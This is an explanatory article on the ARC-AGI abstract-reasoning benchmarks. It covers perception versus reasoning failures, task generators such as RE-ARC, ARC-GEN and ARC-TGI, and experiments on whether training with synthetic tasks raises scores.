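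People and machines also fail differently. On the evaluation tasks, a second attempt raised people's success rate from 47.8% to 60.2%, but a GPT-4o-based solver's rate rose only from 38.5% to 42.0%. More than a quarter of people's wrong answers had the wrong grid height or width, compared with 8% of the solver's.

### How ARC-AGI-2 made the tasks harder

Chollet and colleagues kept the format and made ARC-AGI-2 harder mainly by writing rules with more parts that depend on one another.

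One way is to include symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. In the public task e3721c99, some coloured rectangles with holes act as a key. Other shapes in the grid take the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes. Here is an invented miniature of that task, with one demonstration pair:

```
Input                  Output

2 2 2 0 3 3 3 3 3      2 2 2 0 3 3 3 3 3
2 0 2 0 3 0 3 0 3      2 0 2 0 3 0 3 0 3
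2 2 2 0 3 3 3 3 3      2 2 2 0 3 3 3 3 3
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1      1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
5 5 5 5 0 5 5 5 0      2 2 2 2 0 3 3 3 0
5 0 0 5 0 5 0 5 0      2 0 0 2 0 3 0 3 0
5 5 5 5 0 5 5 5 0      2 2 2 2 0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0 5 0 5 0      0 0 0 0 0 3 0 3 0
0 0 0 0 0 5 5 5 0      0 0 0 0 0 3 3 3 0
```

A solver might work through it like this:

1. Everything above the row of 1s stays the same, and the shapes below it change colour. Their new colours, 2 and 3, both appear above the row, so the top part may be a key.
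2. Something about each lower shape must pick out its colour. It can't be the exact outline, because neither lower shape is a copy of one in the key.
3. The number of black cells inside a shape doesn't work either. The lower left shape has two, like the shape in colour 3, but it turns into colour 2.
4. Those two black cells form a single hole. Counting holes gives one for the left shape and two for the right, which matches the key.
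5. In the test grid, the solver reads the new key, counts the holes in each shape and fills in the colours.

Matching by size would also fit this pair, since the smaller shape takes the colour of the smaller shape in the key. The task would need another pair to rule out matching by size. If the key in the test grid paired two holes with colour 8, a solver that had learned "two holes means colour 3" would fail. It has to learn how to use a key, which is a more abstract rule than any of the colour assignments.

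Other tasks have several rules that interact. In task 898e7135, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and put each one into the hole of the same shape. An object fits its hole only at the right size, so it is hard to confirm one rule without the others.

Other rules depend on context. In task b5ca7ac4, shapes stack up at the sides of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes left or right. A solver that finds the stacking rule but misses the role of the outline will put some shapes on the wrong side, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for the shapes it places correctly.

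Some tasks also require the solver to apply one rule many times. In cbebaa4b, each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up, so the solver has to work out all the earlier positions to find the last one.

AI systems' scores fell sharply at first. In May 2025, o3 at its medium setting scored 3.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 53% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues list no system that did better on ARC-AGI-2, and they don't generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful.

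### Do machines fail at seeing or at reasoning?

A person looking at the coloured version of the miniature task sees the holes immediately. A language model usually gets the grid as rows of digits, where a cell's right-hand neighbour comes next but the cell below it comes nine places later, or 30 places later in a grid 30 cells wide. The model has to keep track of the columns before it can tell where a hole is.

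In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that people also find these puzzles much harder when they are presented as lists of numbers. The researchers suspect that machines do badly on such tests mainly because they misperceive the objects, and much less because they can't find the rule.

They tested this on models that accept images. In the ordinary condition, a model saw all the images in a puzzle and answered. In the other, it first described each image in words without seeing the rest, then solved the puzzle with the descriptions to help. Since each description covered only one image, the descriptions couldn't give away the rule. On Mini-ARC, a simplified version of the benchmark with smaller grids, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 8% to 20%. On two other sets of visual puzzles, success rates rose by 11 and 12.5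 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' working and classified each failure by its earliest mistake. They attribute about 80% of failures to perception, but some of these tasks might still be failed if the models read the grids correctly, because the models could then make a reasoning mistake. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, the descriptions reduced GPT-4o's perception failures from 39 to 24, but its reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13, so it solved only seven more tasks.

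Seeing and reasoning aren't sharply separate, either. Someone who describes a shape as "a rectangle with one hole" has already chosen terms that make the rule simple, and is much closer to the answer than someone who describes the same shape as ten cells of colour 5.

*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, 2024) gives clearer evidence that the form of the grid matters. Li trained a separate network on each task with plenty of examples, so no network had to infer a rule from three pairs. The networks still needed built-in help with two-dimensional layout, positions and objects. With that help, they scored close to 100% on more than half of the 400 public tasks.

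*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver for unseen tasks that uses a standard image-recognition network and no language. The solver places each grid at a random position and scale on a larger 64-by-64 canvas, reads the canvas in two-by-two patches, and predicts the colour of every output cell. Hu and colleagues first trained it on the 400 public training tasks, with 1,000 extra pairs per task from RE-ARC's generators. They then used test-time training on each new task, which took about 70 seconds per task.

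With 18 million weights, tiny by current standards, the network solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. A combination of two networks solved 60.4%, about what the average person in *H-ARC* solved with two attempts. About half of the single network's score came from built-in knowledge of images, since a plain version without it scored 27.7 points lower. Encoding positions by row and column instead of along a single line accounted for 16.2 of those points, and the canvas accounted for the other 11.5.

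ARC-AGI assumes that every solver has a grasp of very elementary geometry, including row and column positions. A person sees these positions in the grid, while a model that reads digits has to reconstruct them, so comparing the two isn't quite fair.

A machine can also find the rule and still get a large grid wrong. If it gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete a 100-cell grid correctly 90% of the time but a 900-cell grid only 41% of the time. Hu and colleagues reduced such errors by having their network solve 510 shifted and rescaled versions of each test input and taking the most common answer. This raised its first-attempt success rate from 35.9% to 49.8%.

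On ARC-AGI-2, the same approach solved only 8.3% of the tasks, or 11.1% with the combined networks. Better vision evidently wasn't enough for rules with several interacting parts, although Hu and colleagues did all the initial training on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which did little to prepare the network for such rules. Reasoning models that read the grids as text have since scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-1, so the text format doesn't prevent models from solving those tasks. Perception seems to explain many of the early failures on simple tasks, but much less of the difference between the two versions of the benchmark.

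### Is there a limit on combining rules?

In their survey, Vahdati and colleagues attributed that difference to a weakness in combining known rules in new ways. They found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whether a system searched for programs, used a neural network or did both. They concluded that current systems share a fundamental limitation.

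Their explanation is that systems search all possible sequences of operations for a solution, whereas people divide a problem into parts and solve each separately. They put the average number of steps per task at 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. With 100 primitive operations to choose from at each step, the extra 1.4 steps would multiply the number of possible sequences by about 630.

But a longer task is harder even for a system that combines rules perfectly, because there are more steps to get wrong. If such a system gets each step right 60% of the time, it will solve about 51% of tasks with 1.3 steps and 25% of tasks with 2.7 steps.

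The last column below shows the ARC-AGI-2 score each system would get by this reasoning, given the success rate per step implied by its ARC-AGI-1 score. The actual scores for the ARChitects and o3 come from Chollet and colleagues, and the rest from Vahdati and colleagues. Pang and Berman are researchers whose systems use language models to write and revise candidate solutions.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Factor of the drop | ARC-AGI-2 score expected from extra steps alone |
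|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects (2024) | 56.0% | 2.5% | 22 | 30% |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | 18 | 27% |
| Pang | 77.1% | 26.0% | 3.0 | 58% |
| Berman | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.7 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 1.1 | 92% |

This calculation is crude because it treats every task as having the average number of steps, and what counts as one step is partly subjective. Still, every system did worse on ARC-AGI-2 than the extra steps alone would predict, so something else made the tasks harder. The survey's explanation, that the systems are weak at combining rules, could be right.

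Vahdati and colleagues consider this the only candidate explanation because they regard the number of steps as the one systematic difference between the two versions. But Chollet and colleagues also gave the new tasks larger grids and more objects, and made them less like patterns found elsewhere. These changes would also lower the score of a system that relied on familiar patterns or occasionally miscopied cells.

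The table also shows that the drop varied from a factor of around 20 for some systems of 2024 and early 2025 to close to 1 for the best model in the survey, rather than staying at a constant factor of two to three. The low factor is partly arithmetic, since a score that starts at 96% and stays high can't fall by a large factor. Gemini 3 Deep Think's failure rate still rose almost fourfold, from 4% to 15.4%. The evidence was also thin, since only 15 of the papers reported any result on ARC-AGI-2.

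Vahdati and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models were closing the gap, but argue that this progress depended on spending $7 to $14 per task. They note that the best contest entry of 2025, which used little computing power, reached only 24%. Their argument has not held up, since Faisal reports that four offline entries passed 85% in the 2026 contest.

The limit therefore did not apply to every system that runs on modest hardware. But the new scores don't prove that machines have become good at combining unfamiliar rules. A system that had practised on thousands of puzzles with a colour key could treat "read the key, count the holes, recolour" as one familiar operation, and score higher without getting better at combining rules it had never seen together.

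## How can the generator behind a task be reverse-engineered?

To practise on thousands of puzzles similar to a given task, a system needs a program that generates them. Most ARC-AGI tasks never had such a program, because people wrote them by hand. Reverse-engineering the generator therefore means writing a new program that produces puzzles the original author could plausibly have written.

Such a program can imitate the original work at three levels:

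- more examples of a known task, such as new grids in which blocks fall to the floor;
- new tasks built from known parts, such as one in which only the blocks inside a frame fall;
- the habits of the people who write the hidden tasks, such as which parts they like to combine and how hard they make the result.

Researchers can fully check generated examples only for a known task, by comparing them with the published grids. For a new task, software can confirm that one program turned every input into its output, but a person still has to judge whether the examples make the rule clear. Checking an imitation of the task authors' habits would require comparing it with the hidden tasks, which outsiders can't see.

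### A generator for the falling task

Here is an example generator for the three-row task in which blocks fall to the floor:

```
make_pair:
    width  = random whole number from 3 to 6
    count  = random whole number from 1 to width - 1
    input  = black grid with 3 rows and width columns
    output = black grid of the same size

    pick count different columns at random
    for each picked column:
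        colour = random whole number from 1 to 9
        set the top cell of the column in input to colour
        set the bottom cell of the column in output to colour

    if solve(input) equals output, return the pair
    otherwise start again

solve(grid):
    for each column:
        take out the coloured cells
        put them back at the bottom, in the same order
    return the grid
```

The second program, `solve`, is a verifier that computes the output by applying the rule to the input grid alone. `make_pair` builds both grids together, so it doesn't need to derive the output from the input. If the programmer makes a mistake in one program, the two outputs will usually differ.

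This generator can make 513,216 different pairs, including all four in the original task. The programmer chooses every range in it and can use the published grids to spot a range that is too narrow. For example, a generator that used one colour per grid could not produce the third demonstration pair, which has blocks in colours 4 and 1.

It is harder to tell when a choice is too wide. Suppose the programmer lets blocks start in any row, and one column gets a 3 at the top and a 5 in the middle:

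| Row | Input | Output if blocks fall | Output if the grid turns upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Both rules fit every published pair, so the programmer has to pick one and can't tell from those pairs whether the choice is right. Checking a generator against the published grids therefore fully tests it only for examples similar to those grids.

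### RE-ARC

*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents a generator and a verifier for each of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The project is called RE-ARC, for "reverse-engineering". Both kinds of program use a library of grid operations that Hodel had published earlier. The median generator has 40 lines of code, and the median verifier calls 18 of the library's operations.

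Hodel wanted the examples to vary as much as each rule allowed. If a task's original grids all had the same size or number of objects, but the rule didn't depend on it, he let that value vary. For each new example, the generator picks such values at random from as wide a range as seemed reasonable. It picks unrelated values separately, including height and width in most tasks. Hodel kept the official limits of 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. Every generator can make at least 10,000 different examples, and most can make far more.

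To make a random object, a generator typically chooses a number of cells, adds neighbouring cells one at a time until it reaches that number, and colours the result. It then tries a random empty spot and rejects it if the object would cover something it shouldn't. When this would fail too often, the generator first lists the spots that work and picks one. For some reversible rules, Hodel found it easier to work backwards. For a task that shrinks a picture to half its size, for example, a generator could draw the small picture first and enlarge it to get the input.

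The verifiers then filter out bad examples. According to *RE-ARC*, the project's documentation, the released file contains 1,000 verified examples for each task, or 400,000 in total. For the median task, the programs produce about 1,000 different verified examples per second.

The verifiers also match the original examples in all but 11 tasks. In five of those, either the original examples contained errors or Hodel slightly changed the rule. In the other six, the verifier fails on one original example.

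A user can ask for easier or harder examples by setting a range between 0 and 1, which restricts the random choice of quantities such as grid height and the number of objects. If a height can be anything from 1 to 30, a range from 1/3 to 1 limits it to 10 to 30. Hodel also provides two measures of a finished example's difficulty, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

*RNG-Difficulty* is the average of the random numbers that the generator drew while making the example. Hodel calls this measure heavily flawed. It includes numbers from failed attempts, and it gives the same weight to a number that sets how many objects there are as to one that sets the size of a single object.

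*PSO-Difficulty* uses the finished grids:

PSO-Difficulty = (P/1800 + S/10 + O/P) / 3

P is the number of cells in the input and output together, at most 1,800. S is the number of different colours, including black. O is the number of objects, where an object is a set of horizontally or vertically connected cells of one colour, so the black background usually counts as an object. The first pair of the falling task has 18 cells, two colours and four objects (a block and a background in each grid), so its difficulty is (0.01 + 0.2 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.14.

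If the same grid were 30 columns wide and still had one block, the difficulty would drop to 0.11, because the objects would make up a smaller share of the cells. It seems odd to call the wider grid easier. More importantly, neither measure reflects how hard the rule is to find. Hodel offers them mainly as inspiration and advises researchers to choose measures that suit their own experiments.

He also acknowledges that the true rule of a task is "not well-defined". He wanted most people who had seen only the original examples to be able to solve any generated example within three guesses, but he doesn't guarantee it.

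In some tasks, RE-ARC widened the range of inputs too far. *PotARCin* cites task a85d4709, where each row of a three-by-three input has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. RE-ARC's version allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. This rule agrees with the demonstrations, but somebody who has only seen three columns has little reason to think of regions.

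In the same study, five AI models wrote programs for the rules they inferred from the original demonstrations. The programs were about 3% accurate on RE-ARC's wider examples. With examples closer to the originals, even the weakest model passed this test and four others on 21% of the tasks. Much of the drop comes from the choice of examples, so a low score on RE-ARC's examples is weak evidence that a solver misunderstood the original task.

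### ARC-GEN

*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes a set of generators from Google that cover the same 400 tasks as RE-ARC but imitate the original examples much more closely. In task 543a7ed5, for instance, three pink boxes lie on a cyan 15 by 15 grid, and some have holes. The output adds a green border around each box and fills the holes with yellow. RE-ARC varies the number of boxes, their colours and the size of the grid. ARC-GEN keeps these fixed and varies the position and size of the boxes and holes. Users who want more variety can override the settings, for example to get eight boxes on a 28 by 28 grid.

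Each generator in ARC-GEN first chooses settings, such as the positions of the boxes, and then draws both grids from them. Because a person can also enter the settings by hand, Moffitt found settings that reproduce every original example. In the falling task, this would mean entering width 5, with colours 4, 4 and 1 in columns 2, 3 and 5, and checking that the generator produces the third demonstration pair. The code repository, Google's *ARC-GEN* (2025), includes a command that runs the check, and all 400 generators pass.

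Checking that a generator can reproduce the original grids catches generators that are too narrow. A generator for task 543a7ed5 that only draws boxes without holes would be easier to write, but it couldn't reproduce the original grids, and a solver that ignored holes would get all of its examples right.

Moffitt also tested the two collections with programs from BARC, a project that generates new tasks and had programs for 108 of the original ones. These programs passed on ARC-GEN's examples for all 108 tasks, but on RE-ARC's for only four. They probably relied on things that never change in the original task, such as the number of boxes, so the failures don't mean that RE-ARC's examples are wrong. RE-ARC's verifiers, written for the wider tasks, passed on ARC-GEN's examples for all 400.

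Google needed close imitations for a programming contest. NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* (2025) explains that contestants competed to write the shortest correct Python program for each task, and that the organisers hoped to collect reference solutions for the benchmark. If the organisers had tested programs only on the handful of original grids, a contestant could have stored the answers in compressed form and ignored the rule. ARC-GEN supplied 100,000 examples, about 250 per task, and a program had to get every one right. Storing that many answers would have made a program far too long to win.

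What counts as correct still depends on the examples, though. For the falling task, this program of 18 characters reverses the order of the rows:

```
p=lambda g:g[::-1]
```

A program that flips the grid would pass any number of tests from a generator that puts blocks only in the top row, but it would soon fail if blocks could also start in the middle. The flip fits all the published grids, so its success in a contest would depend on which generator the contest used.

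Moffitt expected ARC-AGI-2 to need an entirely new class of generators because of its symbols and interacting rules. According to Google, ARC-GEN has covered 500 additional tasks from ARC-AGI-2 since March 2026, less than five months after the paper appeared. People can evidently write generators for tasks they can see, even when the rules interact.

### Why random examples can make a task unsolvable

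RE-ARC and ARC-GEN make one pair at a time. To get a whole task, one could draw four pairs, use three as demonstrations and keep the last as the test. The task could still be impossible to solve, even if every pair is correct.

*ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task in which 3×3 objects follow one rule and 5×5 objects follow another. Suppose each grid has one object and a coin flip decides its size. The chance that none of the three demonstrations has an object of the same size as the one in the test is (1/2)³, or 12.5%, and the solver would then have to guess the rule. With four equally likely sizes, each with its own rule, the chance would rise to (3/4)³, or 42%.

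A task can also fail because something that should stay the same changes from pair to pair. In a version of the falling task, for example, the floor could be on any side of the grid. If the generator chose a side separately for each pair, the blocks might fall down in one demonstration, left in the next and up in the third, and nobody could tell which way they should fall in the test. The side has to be the same throughout a task, though it can differ between tasks.

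A human author avoids these problems by choosing the examples as a set. ARC-TGI, short for ARC Task Generators Inventory, does this in code. Each generator has one function that makes an input grid, one that applies the rule, and one that puts together the whole task. For the falling task, the last of these might look like this:

```
make_task:
    floor = random choice of bottom, top, left or right
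    repeat:
        make three demonstration pairs and one test pair with this floor
    until at least one demonstration rules out a plain flip
    return the task
```

In ARC-TGI, the conditions at this stage can forbid colours or shapes that appear only in the test and require the demonstrations to include every variation a solver needs to see. If a set of pairs breaks a condition, the generator discards it and samples another.

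Lehmann and colleagues released 461 "task generators", so named because each produces complete tasks. Of these, 180 are for Mini-ARC, 215 for ARC-AGI-1 and 66 for ARC-AGI-2. Each follows the rule of a known task and varies only details such as the direction of movement, so they do the same job as RE-ARC and ARC-GEN.

The generators also produce a written explanation and a short solution program for each task, and the software checks that the program reproduces every output. To check that the examples make sense together, contributors spent 14 months inspecting random tasks and correcting the generators. AI models wrote working code on the first attempt for 40% of the generators, but people had to write part of the code for 35%.

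Lehmann and colleagues then tested AI models on 50 tasks from each of 200 generators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 50% on average, and the best of 11 open models, Qwen3-30B, solved 21%. Qwen3-30B solved at least one task from 148 of the generators, but more than 80% of the tasks from only 16. The models often solved one version of a task but failed another with the same rule, which testing on a single version would not have shown.

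The researchers also trained three smaller models on tasks from these generators. On new tasks from the same generators, Phi-4 improved from 8% to 16% and Llama-3.1-8B from 6% to 17%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 9% to 6%. On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the trained Phi-4 and Llama models scored about 8% and 5%. Versions trained on the original public training tasks scored about 3% each, so training on the generated tasks helped a little on tasks with other rules.

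### From known tasks to hidden ones

For the public training tasks, RE-ARC removed the limit on examples that Chollet had wanted to keep.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, measured how much extra examples can help with a known task. They trained the small image-recognition network of Hu and colleagues on 1,600 new tasks. It solved 17.6% of the test inputs when given three examples per task and 77.4% when given 24. The higher score beat all the much larger reasoning models in the study, but those models had seen only three examples per task.

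But nobody can write an example generator without first knowing the task's rule, as Hodel did for each public task. A solver that understood a hidden task that well would not need more examples. The half a million pairs from the falling generator contain no information about how to match shapes to a colour key by counting holes.

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on tasks from ARC-TGI's generators. The best model solved 54.4% of new tasks from the same generators, but at most 3.5% of the original ARC-AGI evaluation tasks, which use rules it had not trained on. Those tasks are also harder, so unfamiliar rules may explain only part of the difference.

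After training on grids of up to 15 by 15, the same model solved 68.5% of new tasks with small grids but only 24.3% with larger ones, although the rules were familiar and the tasks came from the same generators. At least for small models, training on a generator's output can teach a narrower skill than the rule in the generator's code.

To prepare for hidden tasks, a developer needs practice tasks with new rules. Mondorf and colleagues built their 1,600 tasks by combining a layout, a selector that picks out some of the objects, and an action. In one task, red cells lie inside and outside a yellow frame, and those inside turn green. Replacing "inside the frame" with "above the frame" gives another task. Each combination is a program, so a computer can generate any number of examples.

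The team reviewed all of these tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations. At the same rate, 100,000 unreviewed tasks would include about 6,200 faulty ones. BARC and NVARC, two projects that generate new tasks for training, face the same problem.

A task can also be clear but unlike anything in the hidden sets. The public tasks give some idea of the hidden ones, since the benchmark's designers chose both, but they don't show what the designers saved for the hidden sets. Outsiders can test their guesses only indirectly, by training a solver on generated tasks and submitting it. If its score rises, the generated tasks may have resembled the hidden ones, or the training may have taught the solver something more general.

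## Does training on generated tasks raise scores on unseen tasks?

A simple formula shows how familiar rules and the ability to work out new ones both contribute to a solver's score:

score = c × s<sub>1</sub> + (1 − c) × s<sub>2</sub>

Here c is coverage, the share of test tasks whose rules, or closely related ones, appeared in training. The solver's success rate is s<sub>1</sub> on those tasks and s<sub>2</sub> on equally hard tasks that training did not cover.

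Suppose a solver gets 95% of the tasks inside its coverage right and 30% of the tasks outside it. Its score then depends on how much of the test its practice happened to cover:

| Coverage | Points from familiar rules | Points from unfamiliar rules | Score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 30% | 0 |
| 20% | 19 | 24 | 43% | 13 |
| 70% | 66.5 | 9 | 75.5% | 45.5 |

The solver is equally good at working out new rules in all three rows. The last column shows how far its score exceeds the 30% it would get on a test with only unfamiliar rules. This can happen without anyone cheating or seeing a hidden task.

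Coverage, the share of test tasks whose rules appeared in training, can't be worked out from the score alone. If more training raises a solver's score from 43% to 75.5%, coverage may have grown from 20% to 70% while the solver's success rates on familiar and unfamiliar rules stayed the same. Or coverage may have stayed at 20% while the success rate on unfamiliar rules rose from 30% to about 71%. Telling these apart would require test tasks whose rules definitely did not appear in training, and outsiders can't see the rules of the hidden tasks.

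The formula is a simplification, because a task can be partly familiar. Training on tasks where blocks fall to the floor helps a solver with tasks where blocks slide left until they hit a wall, but less than it helps with other tasks where blocks fall.

Testing whether generated tasks raise scores at all is easier. A researcher could train two copies of a system in the same way, except that only one is trained on the generated tasks, and test both several times. Contest teams rarely do this because they want the highest score and tend to change several things at once.

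### BARC's remixed programs

Nguyen and Trinh (2026) note in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that the highest-scoring systems of 2024 and 2025 trained on generated tasks. RE-ARC supplied new examples of known rules, while the 2024 project BARC generated new rules.

For BARC, researchers wrote seed programs by hand for public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. They gave these to a language model as examples and had it write new programs that varied and mixed their ideas. They then ran each new program to produce grids. For instance, the model might combine a seed in which blocks fall with one in which the number of holes determines a shape's colour, and write a task in which only shapes with a hole fall. A modest amount of human work could produce hundreds of thousands of tasks this way.

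According to Nguyen and Trinh, BARC checked that the generated code ran, but its published description mentions no check that two programs follow different rules or that a task's demonstration pairs are enough to identify its rule. Some of the hundreds of thousands of tasks may therefore be duplicates or impossible to solve.

The researchers used the tasks to train two kinds of model with the same architecture. One kind wrote a Python program for the rule, which a computer could test on the demonstration pairs before applying it to the test input. The other wrote the output grid directly. The models that wrote programs did better at exact calculations and at combining several concepts, while the direct models did better when the rule depended on a looser visual impression. Since both kinds were trained on the same tasks, the difference must come from whether they wrote a program or a grid.

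Contest entrants found the same split. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the Foundation's report on that year's contest, reports that the best entry using only one of the two approaches scored around 40%, and that all the top scores came from combining both.

In *LiW24*, a summary of the BARC paper, superflash41 reports that BARC's combined system solved 56.75% of the public evaluation tasks. That is close to the 60.2% that people averaged with two attempts. superflash41 also reports that scores rose as the researchers added more synthetic tasks, but that adding more hand-written seeds brought diminishing returns.

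The researchers varied the amount of generated data within one system, so their results are fairly good evidence that generated tasks raise scores on tasks a model has never seen. The results don't show why the scores rose, because each extra batch of remixed programs both gives the model more practice at inferring rules and makes it more likely that one of the programs matches the rule of an evaluation task.

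The result about seeds is weak evidence, but if new human ideas added little, the early seeds probably already contained most of the ingredients that the evaluation tasks needed. The success of Wind's hand-written functions in 2020 also suggested this. With so many shared ingredients, a large number of remixes could cover many of the evaluation tasks even if nobody designed them to.

### NVARC and test-time training

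NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using many more synthetic tasks than real ones. *ARC Prize 2025* describes it as a development of the ARChitects' winning 2024 entry, with test-time training.

Nguyen and Trinh describe how the released version of NVARC works. It is a language model with about four billion weights whose vocabulary its makers cut to 16 symbols, including the ten colours and a line break. For each new task, the software does the following:

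1. It makes 128 variants of the task's demonstrations, using the eight ways to turn or mirror a grid and 16 ways to swap the colours. It trains a temporary set of extra weights on them.
2. It shows the model each test input in 16 such variants. For each one it searches for likely output grids, cell by cell, and abandons any partial grid whose probability falls below 20%.
3. It converts the candidates back to the original orientation and colours. A candidate gains a point each time the search finds it and loses points if the model considers it unlikely in eight fresh variants.
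4. It submits the two candidates with the most points and discards the temporary weights before the next task.

The 128 variants are generated data too, but they all follow the rule of the task at hand, and the software makes them only from pairs that every solver receives. Anything the model learns from them therefore comes from the task's own examples, and the benchmark is supposed to measure this kind of learning. Synthetic tasks, by contrast, give the model experience of other rules before the test begins.

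How much test-time training contributes by itself is unclear. Nguyen and Trinh ran the released model without it and scored 10.42% on the semi-private tasks, compared with an average of 28.96% for the normal procedure. But they had also removed the search and let another model choose two of the candidates, so the drop of 18.5 percentage points has several causes. In a much smaller test, they changed only the test-time training. It raised the number of solved tasks from two to six out of 30 synthetic tasks, and solved test inputs from two to three out of 18 in the public evaluation set.

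Before the contest, the NVARC team trained the model on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. According to NVIDIA's account of the win, the team built the synthetic puzzles in stages, using increasingly strong open models and breaking tasks down into concepts. As a result, the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns" and did not have to search for whole programs.

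That sounds a lot like coverage. If training has covered enough rules, the model only has to recognise which one applies at test time and adjust the details. But this is a company's description of its own method, and recognising and adapting patterns could also include a useful general skill.

Two comparisons with the ARChitects seem to show what the synthetic puzzles were worth, but neither isolates them:

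- The ARChitects came second in 2025 with 16.53%, or 7.5 points less than NVARC. By then they had switched to a different kind of network, one that fills in a grid in any order and repeatedly revises it, so the two entries differed in more than their data.
- The ARChitects' 2024 system, whose design NVARC had copied, scored only 2.5% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. NVARC scored about ten times as much with a similar procedure, but it also used a newer language model.

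The synthetic puzzles probably contributed to the tenfold increase, because they made up most of the training data. To measure how much they contributed, someone would have to train NVARC again on the real puzzles alone.

### An experiment with more synthetic tasks

Nguyen and Trinh trained the released NVARC model further on real tasks, synthetic tasks or a mixture, and tested each version on the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. This is close to a direct comparison of training with and without generated tasks, which contest teams usually skip.

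Their real tasks were all the public tasks from both versions of the benchmark, including the public evaluation tasks and their answers. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks reappear in ARC-AGI-2, so the 1,920 records cover 1,147 different tasks. The synthetic tasks came from several generators, which the table describes.

| Further training | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the released model) | 4 | 28.96% |
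| 1,920 real records | 22 | 31.72% |
| The real-task model, trained further with 25% synthetic tasks from a catalogue of 591 mechanisms | 1 | 29.31% |
| A mixture with 86% synthetic tasks from the same catalogue | 1 | 28.47% |
| 1,920 real records and 95,993 tasks from a new collection of 12,000 rules | 1 | 28.61% |
| 1,920 real records and 5,580 synthetic tasks | 1 | 28.06% |
| 1,090 real tasks and 36,000 synthetic tasks covering every grid size | 2 | 26.88% |

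None of the synthetic mixtures matched the model trained on real tasks alone, but most of the mixtures had only one run. When Nguyen and Trinh repeated identical runs, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a single run can easily be three or four points too high or too low. A score of 28.61% therefore doesn't prove that the 95,993 tasks were useless, let alone harmful.

The evidence is stronger when the runs are combined. The six runs trained on mixtures that included synthetic tasks average 28.0%, which is 3.7 points below the model trained on real tasks alone. That gap is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be chance. The average is also 0.9 points below the released model, which had no further training, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

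In some of the runs, the model got much less practice on real tasks, which is a simpler explanation for the result than synthetic tasks cancelling the benefit of real ones. The model trained only on real tasks took 34,000 training steps, each on one example. For the run with 95,993 synthetic tasks, Nguyen and Trinh list two variants of each task, so real tasks supplied only about 3,800 of the 196,000 examples, or 2%. Because that run mostly replaced real practice with synthetic practice, it provides little evidence about the effect of adding synthetic practice to the same amount of real practice.

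The run with 5,580 synthetic tasks is a better test because it added them to nearly the same amount of training on real records. It trained for 120,000 steps, using 16 variants of each of its 7,500 tasks and records. About 30,700 of those steps used real records, slightly fewer than in the real-only training. This model scored 28.06%, while the real-task model averaged 33.06% in the same, slightly improved software. The five-point gap is a little more than twice the standard error, so adding the synthetic tasks probably lowered the score.

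Even then, the synthetic rules may not be the cause. The model trained for three and a half times as many steps, and prolonged training of any kind could have damaged what it had learned earlier. A run with 120,000 steps on real tasks alone would help distinguish between these explanations.

The most important limit on all these results is that the released NVARC model had already trained on a collection that was about 90% synthetic. The experiment therefore tests what more synthetic tasks add, not whether the earlier ones were useful. A model with less prior training may benefit more, as two small models did in the ARC-TGI experiments.

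### Different rules are not enough

The 12,000 rules in Nguyen and Trinh's collection are unusually well checked. A computer assembled each rule from basic operations, without a language model. It ran the candidate rules on a fixed set of test grids and kept only those that behaved differently from all the others. For the largest part of the collection, this eliminated more than half of the 89,600 candidates. A task entered the collection only if its input-output pairs ruled out a shortlist of similar rules and none of 12 simple shortcuts, such as cropping the input or swapping colours, solved it.

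BARC and NVARC report no such checks, so this collection is better by the usual standards of variety. But its rules don't look much like those of ARC-AGI-2. In one task, the solver has to find the three topmost objects, align their upper right corners and keep only the cells that all three cover. The rule is definite, but few people would think of it. Nguyen and Trinh didn't test whether people could infer the rules, and the released NVARC model, with test-time training, solved only six of 30 tasks from the collection.

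The grids are different too:

| | Synthetic collection | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose output has the same height and width as the input | 10.2% | 69.8% |
| Typical (median) number of input cells | 750 | 361 |
| Colours per input | always 6 | 5.5 on average |
| Outputs larger than the input | none | 3.4% |

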